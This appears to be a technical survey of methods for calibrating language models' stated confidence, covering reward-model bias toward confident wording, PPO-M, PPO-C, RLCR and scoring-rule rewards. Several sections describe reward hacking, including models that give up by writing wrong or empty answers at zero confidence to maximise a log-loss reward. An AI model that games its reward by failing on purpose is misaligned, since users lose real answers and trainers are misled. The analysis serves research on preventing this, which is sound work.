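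In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove that a reversed label keeps some influence under DPO, IPO and three other variants, however low a probability the model gives it. IPO is the only one of the five for which they find no limit on that influence. Their method multiplies the DPO gradient by a power of the probability that the model gives the label. With a power of 1, the weight of a label that the model rates at 1% falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. Like generalized cross-entropy, this also discounts correct labels that the model rates as very unlikely.

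### Raters and expressions of uncertainty

A reward model that perfectly predicts raters' choices can still make a chatbot overconfident if raters prefer confident answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in four public datasets used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. But they also chose plain texts 9% more often than those with strong claims of certainty, such as "I'm certain".

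The reward model's preferences went the same way but were much stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that were either plain or included phrases such as "I think it's". Plain replies had an average reward of 4.03, replies expressing certainty 0.82 and replies expressing uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain replies means a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one. The raters' mild preference in the datasets would justify a gap well under 1. The comparison is rough, because texts in the datasets differed in many other ways and the short test replies were unlike most of the training data.

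In a trivia game, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty, so a chatbot that merely drops its hedges will seem confident. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more uncertain than certain phrases before preference training, and the reverse afterwards. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, adds that such phrases also vary with the subject of the training text, so they may be a poor guide to a model's own uncertainty.

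Suppose raters prefer a confident version of an answer to a hedged one 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. A reward model that predicts this perfectly gives the confident version a reward that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training a chatbot on these rewards with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the confident version by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The chatbot then almost never hedges, even though the reward model is well calibrated about the raters.

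### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this preference with numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently rated the copy with the high confidence score higher, even when raters had rejected that answer. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often.

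Preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably carried over a bias toward confident language from other text. The data contained few examples of wrong answers being rejected for their high confidence, so the training loss did little to correct this bias.

The first repair, PPO-M, adds those examples. Leng and colleagues made copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores, then trained the reward model to prefer the high score on chosen answers and the low score on rejected ones. The new data reversed the model's preference for high confidence on rejected answers, even though the log loss stayed the same. The model's choices between answers without scores hardly changed.

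The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, gets the reward r for what remains, and compares it with a running average m. The chatbot receives

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For an answer that scores 1 above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 below average, the signs are reversed.

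The table shows the ECE of chatbots' stated confidence when they answered without writing out their reasoning. CommonsenseQA and SciQ are multiple-choice tests, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Before preference training | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
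| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.131 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.040 |

Both repairs lowered ECE in every row, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. But ordinary PPO didn't always make calibration worse. On CommonsenseQA it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, which brought accuracy closer to the model's already high confidence. The repairs did little for GSM8K. After PPO-C, Llama3-8B got only 10% of those problems right when answering directly, yet stated an average confidence of about 90%.

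Neither method is a proper scoring rule for stated confidence. The PPO-C bonus is linear in stated confidence, so a chatbot does best by claiming 100% when its answer's expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below. ECE probably improved because the chatbots started with high confidence in nearly everything, and the methods rewarded them for lowering it on poor answers. Both methods also judge answers by what raters or a reward model prefer rather than by whether they are correct.

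Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparisons to DPO. For Mistral-7B, this calibrated version of DPO cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same extra answers, without the confidence comparisons, cut it to 0.116. On SciQ, the calibrated version raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.097, while ordinary DPO on the extra answers lowered it to 0.015.

### Capping the reward

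Developers can also cap the reward itself. A chatbot in training may find answers that score extremely well because of a flaw in the reward model, a problem called reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested different reward caps during PPO and found that lower caps substantially reduced reward hacking. Raising the penalty for diverging from the reference model, from 0.01 to 0.1, had a similar effect, lowering the reward but raising the chatbot's win rate. The paper also favours S-shaped rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off.

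One such reward is σ(d), where d is now the gap between the reward model's scores for the new answer and for a typical answer from the reference model. Increasing d from 6 to 10 adds only 0.002 to the reward. This limits what the chatbot can gain from an extreme score, while the reward model can still train on ordinary log loss with its unlimited penalty.

In the earlier example, where 80% of raters prefer confident wording, suppose the typical answer is the hedged one. Its reward is σ(0) = 0.5, and the confident version's is σ(1.39) = 0.8. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident version by e³, or about 20, instead of a million. If the chatbot started out hedging 50% of the time, it now hedges about 5% of the time. The cap makes the chatbot favour confident wording much less strongly, but confident wording still gets a higher reward than hedging when the answer is wrong.

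## Training a model to state its confidence

Preference training can make a chatbot sound too confident because raters tend to prefer confident answers. In 2025, two research groups tried scoring a language model's confidence directly. They asked the model questions with known answers and had it state the probability that each of its answers was right, which is called verbalized confidence. They then checked the answers and scored the stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

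If training scored only the stated confidence, a model could be rewarded for deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. One group avoided this by keeping the answers fixed while training the confidence. The other trained both together and added a reward for correct answers.

### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) compare stating a confidence to placing a bet, where a higher confidence is a larger stake. They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA questions. The model first wrote an answer, which training then treated as part of the question. The model then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right), and the PPO algorithm adjusted the model according to the reward for that number alone.

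Dividing the number by 10 gives the stated confidence q. The reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The researchers clipped q to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties, then rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1. The formula printed in the paper would give an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence, but the paper's text describes a limit at both ends. If the rescaling is linear, the rewards are as follows.

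| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that says 10 instead of 9 gains 0.03 if it is right and loses 1.33 if it is wrong, so it should say 10 only if its chance of being right is above 97.8%. Under the Brier score, the cutoff would be 95%. The log reward therefore causes a little extra hedging here, because a model that is 97% sure has to choose between 9 and 10, and it should choose 9 under the log reward but 10 under the Brier score.

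Before training, the model mostly gave confidences of 8 or higher. Afterwards, it used a much wider range, and its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.346 to 0.023 while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The table also includes four other models and a test on QAMPARI, whose questions each have several right answers. In that test, the model stated a separate confidence for each answer it listed.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
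|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.277 | 0.026 | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.321 | 0.092 | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.362 | 0.130 | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.533 | 0.148 | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 25.5% | 24.8% |

Training never rewarded or penalized the wording of an answer, so it did not reinforce bad answers. Accuracy could still have drifted because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, but it changed by less than two percentage points in every case.

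The calibration carried over to some new subjects but not others. Without further training, the Llama-3-8B model trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.115 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.448 for the original model. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.293, about the same as the original model's 0.282, but its confidence became more informative. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

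Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe, a small network that reads the language model's internal numbers and predicts whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, the probe's ECE was 0.019, slightly better than the stated confidence's, but its AUROC was lower (0.82 against 0.86). On the medical questions, its ECE was 0.210. The two repairs for preference training, PPO-M and PPO-C, hardly helped on TriviaQA, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

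The researchers did not try a bounded score, such as the Brier score, in place of log loss. Their results show that a clipped log reward can teach a model to state its confidence without making it evasive, but not that it works better than the Brier score would have.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

If the answer is held fixed, the model can't get better at answering during the same training. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then scores no worse than "I don't know", so the model does best to guess.

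Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed subtracting a Brier penalty from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0, both earn 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that the lowest reward for a right answer therefore equals the highest reward for a wrong one, and suggests adding a margin between them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as RLCR by averaging the payoffs for answering or abstaining over every possible confidence threshold.

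### What an honest attempt earns

Suppose a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, and the model honestly states a confidence of p. It earns 1 − (1 − p)² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong. Its expected reward under RLCR is

p(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

If log loss replaces the Brier score, the model earns 1 + ln p if it is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

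p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, which is also the expected log loss of an honest forecast.

The model can instead give up by writing an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0 under both rewards.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, Brier | Honest attempt, log | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
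| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 64.8% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

With the Brier score, an honest attempt is better than giving up whenever the model has any chance of being right. With log loss, that chance must be above about 64.8%, so a model with a 50% chance of being right on each question would score better by giving up on all of them.

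Researchers call this confidence reward hacking. A model that gives up and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, so this is different from underconfidence. The very large penalties for confident errors don't cause it either, because a model that honestly states 50% confidence never receives one. Its log loss is 0.69 whether it is right or wrong, which outweighs the 0.5 it can expect from the correctness reward.

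### How large the correctness reward must be

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem. Let λ be the correctness reward, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating a confidence of q when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A calibrated model never earns more from an answer that is less likely to be right if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

for every p between 0 and 1. The proof printed in the paper contains some sign errors, but the result is correct and has a short proof that needs no calculus.

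If the model states q and its true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

R(q, p) = λp − pS(q, 1) − (1 − p)S(q, 0).

Let V(p) = R(p, p) be the expected reward for an honest report. Now compare an answer that has a chance p of being right with another that has a chance r. Because the scoring rule is proper, a model that gives the second answer does at least as well by stating r as by stating p. For a fixed report, the expected reward is also a straight line in the true chance. Together, these facts give

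V(r) ≥ R(p, r) = V(p) + (r − p)(λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]).

If the condition holds and r is greater than p, neither factor in the last term is negative, so V(r) is at least V(p) and the better answer earns at least as much as the worse one. If the condition fails at some p above 0, then for any r below p both factors are negative. Their product is positive, so V(r) is greater than V(p) and the model earns more from the worse answer.

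For the Brier score, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. This never exceeds 1, so RLCR's correctness reward of 1 is just large enough. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is large enough for every question.

With a correctness reward of 1, the condition for log loss fails when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. In that range, a model scores higher by making its answer less likely to be right, even if it can't give up completely. For example, it would lose 0.23 on average with an answer that has a 10% chance of being right, but 0.31 with one that has a 25% chance.

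A larger correctness reward quickly shrinks the problem. If a right answer earns 2 points instead of 1, giving up under log loss raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 31%. If it earns 5 points, the threshold falls to about 2%. Clipping removes the problem completely if the correctness reward is large enough. With confidence clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) can't exceed ln 999 (about 6.907), so a correctness reward of 7 would be enough.

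A bounded score can also fail if its penalty is too large relative to the correctness reward. If we triple the Brier penalty and keep the correctness reward at 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p − 3p(1 − p), or p(3p − 2). Giving up then scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds, a slightly higher threshold than under ordinary log loss. Unlike with log loss, though, a large enough finite correctness reward always fixes the problem.

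### When the log reward collapsed and when it didn't

Damani and colleagues compared the log and Brier versions in a five-arm test, and the outcome matched the theory. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy, while the one trained with log loss always abstained, so its accuracy was 0%. By the formulas above, an honest answer with a 34.4% chance of being right earns 0.12 on average with the Brier score and loses 0.30 with log loss, so abstaining was the better choice only under log loss.

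They also compared the two rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The log reward did not collapse there.

| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness plus log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 |

The log version was somewhat less accurate and less well calibrated, but far from useless. The theory describes the best strategy, which training may not find. The algorithm samples 32 responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It can't reinforce giving up and stating a confidence near 0 unless at least one response does so, and a model that starts out highly confident in nearly everything will seldom produce such a response. Once a model's chance of being right is above 27%, small improvements in its answers also raise its expected log reward, so training can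 keep pushing it to answer better even where giving up would earn more.

The test questions were also relatively easy. Damani and colleagues trained on a version of HotpotQA in which two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs, but they report the log reward's results only on ordinary questions with both paragraphs. If the model had learned to give up selectively, it would probably have done so mostly on questions with missing paragraphs. Tan, Lin and colleagues later confirmed the 64.8% threshold and found models giving up in this way under a log reward (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026).

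### What RLCR did to calibration

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and the Brier version of the reward. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it, and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 questions from the modified HotpotQA and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models on the correctness reward alone and asked them for their confidence afterwards.

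| Training data and test | Accuracy, correctness only | ECE, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 0.49 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

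RLCR reduced calibration error in all four comparisons with little loss of accuracy. One question in the modified HotpotQA was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the paragraphs containing the answer were missing. The model trained only on correctness answered "American" with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's output mentioned that Sernas had appeared in French and Italian films, and it answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would have marked both answers wrong.

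The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the correctness-only model the same instruction lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

On some unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model became underconfident. The version trained on HotpotQA got 91.3% of CommonsenseQA questions right but had an ECE of 0.30. Because it was wrong only 8.7% of the time, overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of that error, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.21. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the same model got 12.1% right and had an ECE of 0.34. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of that error, so overconfidence must account for at least 0.22. The model stated too little confidence on an easy dataset and too much on a hard one, which suggests that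 it only partly recognized how difficult each new dataset was. It was trained with a bounded score, so an unlimited penalty can't have caused its underconfidence on CommonsenseQA.

The correctness-only model had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, which happened to match its high accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

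### The Brier score without a correctness reward

Damani and colleagues also tested rewarding only calibration. They continued training the model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions, using the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero, and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

The theory predicts this too. Without a correctness reward, an answer with an honestly stated confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The maximum, 0, comes when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and on a hard question it is much easier to be certain of being wrong. The Brier score's cap on penalties did not prevent this.

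In a second version, the researchers applied the same Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence, leaving the reasoning and the answer out of the training signal. This resembles the method in *Rewarding Doubt*, but with a bounded score. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the ECE was 0.08. Separating the answer from the confidence therefore seems to prevent collapse, whichever score the developer uses. Training both together still gave a better ECE of 0.03. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on correctness may have been a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

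Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of the score. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict which of the correctness-only model's answers were right, once with log loss and once with the Brier score. This second model couldn't change the answers, so it couldn't give up. The table shows its ECE after training on HotpotQA.

| Test dataset | Accuracy of the answers | ECE, log loss | ECE, Brier score |
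|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.63 |

On familiar questions, the two scores gave almost the same calibration. On unfamiliar ones, results differed widely, and neither score was consistently better. The model trained with the Brier score was severely underconfident on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with underconfidence accounting for at least 0.43 of its error. The model trained with log loss was severely overconfident on SimpleQA, with overconfidence accounting for at least 0.51 of its error. We would expect the opposite pattern if log loss's unlimited penalty had made the second model cautious. The differences may be due more to chance in how each model generalized than to the score. After training on HotpotQA, average error over unfamiliar datasets was lower with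 log loss (0.24, against 0.33 with the Brier score), but after training on mathematics it was lower with the Brier score (0.27, against 0.33 with log loss).

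## Comparing scoring rules as training rewards

Damani and colleagues tried only a few ways of combining a correctness reward with a score for stated confidence. Tan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, under 13 reward schemes and repeated some runs with two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The questions came from HotpotQA and two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath. On DeepMath, one bounded reward made the model give up completely, while a reward with an unlimited penalty for confident errors did not.

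### When failure pays

Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A model that has a chance p of being right, and honestly states it, can expect

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

A scheme resists confidence reward hacking if it is proper and V(p) never falls as p rises. Otherwise a model can gain by making its answers worse. For example, a model with a 25% chance of being right can lower that to 10% by writing gibberish 60% of the time.

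The condition that Damani and colleagues proved for a fixed correctness reward also works when the reward varies with confidence. It requires the reward for a right answer, f(p), to be at least the reward for a wrong answer, g(p), at every confidence p. As confidence increases, f never falls and g never rises, so the gap between them is smallest when p is close to zero. A developer therefore only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

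| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Right answer at zero confidence | Largest penalty for a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0 | 1 |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | −1 | 2 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | minus infinity | unlimited |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 0 | unlimited |

A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 under all four schemes, so Brier-2 and Log-1 fail the check and the other two pass.

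In the experiments, even the log penalties were finite. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the researchers converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202, so the log penalty could not exceed ln 202, or about 5.3. Under Log-1, a right answer given with the lowest confidence earned a reward of −4.3.

Tan and colleagues also tried multiplying both log terms by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0, slightly more than a wrong one. The scaling has the same effect as keeping ordinary log loss and raising the correctness reward from 1 to 5.3.

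### Accuracy on easy and hard questions

The modified HotpotQA questions are easy if the model has both paragraphs it needs, medium if one is missing and hard if both are missing. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% | 39% | 42% |
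| Log-1 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log scaled by 1/ln 202 | 63% | 42% | 21% | 53% | 41% | 43% |
| Brier-2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier-1 | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% | 38% | 40% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61% | 40% | 19% | 33% | 23% | 29% |

Under Log-1, the model gave up most often on the questions it was least likely to get right. On the modified HotpotQA, it kept about a third of its accuracy on easy questions but only a tenth on hard ones. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

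Brier-2 did similar damage even though its penalty can't exceed 2. If a model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, an attempt earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so giving up is better. The threshold for Log-1 is higher, at 64.8%, which fits its larger losses on the modified HotpotQA. Both schemes reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath, where the model trained on correctness alone was right about half the time or less at every difficulty.

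Log-1 and its scaled version have the same shape, and both had finite penalties in practice. They differed only in the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a correct answer, which determined whether the model kept trying to answer.

Models did not always fully follow the incentive to fail. On ordinary HotpotQA, accuracy was 65.7% under correctness alone and 64.7% under Log-1. On hard BigMath questions, it fell further, from 32.3% to 27.5%, but a model that followed its incentives perfectly would have given up on most of them. Such a partial loss is easy to miss because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model gives up on its hardest questions.

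Without any correctness reward, log loss and the Brier score both reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets.

### The Brier-log hybrid

Tan and colleagues credit the hybrid to Sean Wu and co-authors. The hybrid passes the check despite its unlimited penalty because it treats correct answers given with low confidence differently than log loss does.

| Stated confidence | Log-1, right | Log-1, wrong | Hybrid, right | Hybrid, wrong |
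|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.61 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.00005 |
| 25% | −0.39 | −0.29 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.89 | −2.30 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −4.61 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

A model that states 25% confidence under Log-1 loses more if its answer is right than if it is wrong. Log loss has an unlimited penalty for giving a low probability to the actual outcome, even when that outcome is a correct answer. The hybrid drops the penalty for low confidence in correct answers and keeps the one for confident errors.

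The hybrid is still strictly proper. The expected reward for stating q is

q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q equals p. An honest attempt earns p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is positive for any p above zero. Giving up earns 0.

The formula comes from an imagined quiz with a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t. Averaging its points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the hybrid. For instance, a right answer earns its point only at thresholds below q, so it averages q points. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds count for more, gives the RLCR reward instead.

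Accuracy under the hybrid stayed within 2.5 percentage points of accuracy under the correctness-only reward on three datasets but fell by 13 to 20 points on DeepMath. The check doesn't predict this drop because it applies to a model that already states honest probabilities. The drop may have occurred because the model started out overconfident. If it states 95% confidence on questions it gets right 45% of the time, it earns an average of −0.70 under the hybrid and −0.05 under Brier-1, while giving up would earn 0. Lowering its confidence to 45% would earn more, 0.12 under the hybrid, but the model may learn to give up first.

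The hybrid also rewards a weak model less for improving. Raising an honest model's chance of being right from 40% to 50% adds 0.06 to its expected reward under the hybrid, 0.09 under Brier-1 and 0.10 under correctness alone.

### A scale from overconfidence to underconfidence

Two proper rewards can have the same best answer but differ in how they penalize overstating and understating confidence. The next table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating a 70% chance of being right.

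| Scheme | Lost by stating 90% | Lost by stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Overconfidence-4 belongs to a family of rewards that Tan and colleagues designed to fall between Brier-1 and correctness alone. A second family, Underconfidence-k, falls between Brier-1 and the hybrid. Together they form a scale from correctness alone, at the overconfident end, to the hybrid, at the underconfident end. Log-1 is not on the scale because only schemes that pass the check are included.

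The researchers measured bias as accuracy minus average stated confidence, and it mostly followed the order of the scale. On BigMath, training on correctness alone left Qwen2.5-3B the most overconfident. Overconfidence-1000, the closest scheme on the scale, left it slightly less overconfident. Brier-1 and the hybrid both left it well calibrated, so even the steepest penalty for overconfidence did not make the model underconfident. The other datasets and models showed the same trend, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the figures.

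Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model unsure of its chance of being right gets the best expected score by stating its overall probability of being right. It therefore has no incentive to lean in the direction the rule favours, contrary to what Tan and colleagues write. The differences in the table matter while the model's stated probabilities are still inaccurate, because training then corrects errors in one direction more strongly than errors in the other.

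The researchers also suggest a way to make a model abstain when its chance of being right is low. Starting from a scheme that passes the check, the developer chooses a threshold s, then subtracts f(s) from the reward for right answers and g(s) from the reward for wrong ones. V(p) then falls until p reaches s and rises afterwards. A model that can give up completely would do so even when its chance of being right is well above s, although the researchers describe s as the chance below which abstaining is better. With Brier-1 and s = 0.3, an honest attempt earns (p − 0.3)² and giving up earns 0.09, so an attempt is better only when p is above 0.6. To make the model abstain below 30%, the developer would have to set s at 0.15.

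### Forecasting news events

A model that predicts news events can't influence them, so it can't improve its score by failing. Forecasting therefore shows how the scores affect stated probabilities when the model doesn't have that option. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news, such as whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4% over the year. The model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date, reasoned about them and stated a probability.

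The researchers trained five versions of the model, each with a different strictly proper score as the only reward for a valid forecast. They kept the data, number of training steps and other settings the same. They also clipped probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log penalty at about 6.9.

Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they tested two beta scores, which weight decision thresholds differently. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to a threshold of 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) to a threshold of 50%.

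The table shows results for 965 new questions, with five forecasts each. AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
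| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Before training | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The events happened 28.5% of the time. A forecaster who always predicted 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204 and a log loss of 0.598, so the trained models had modest skill.

Models trained with the log reward gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, rather than moving their forecasts towards 50%. Their forecasts also generally matched the frequency of events more closely.

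The log-trained model had the lowest ECE, but the differences between the leading rewards are small and partly due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. ECE averaged 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, but the worst log run (0.063) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059). The average AUROC was the same for both rewards.

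Beta(8,8) did little to improve calibration, although it is bounded and strictly proper. It gives almost no weight to errors at low probabilities, and most of these events were unlikely. If an event has a 5% chance, forecasting 20% instead of 5% adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score but only about 0.0005 to the expected Beta(8,8) penalty. How a score weights errors at different probabilities can therefore matter more than whether its penalty is capped.

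#### Steadier or better-informed forecasts

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each version's improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is the part of a forecast that tracks what will happen, and noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome. The figures are percentages of the original model's estimated Brier score.

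| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The totals are almost equal, but the log-trained model improved mainly by becoming steadier, and the Brier-trained model mainly by getting better at telling events apart. The same contrast appeared in the repeated runs. Log loss may discourage occasional extreme forecasts, though the study doesn't test this. When the event happens, a random swing from 5% to 0.5% raises the penalty far more under log loss than under the Brier score.

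Someone who acts on a single forecast benefits from a model whose forecasts vary little, but averaging several forecasts removes some of that variation. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model had a slightly lower log loss than the log-trained one (0.503 against 0.505) and a lower Brier score.

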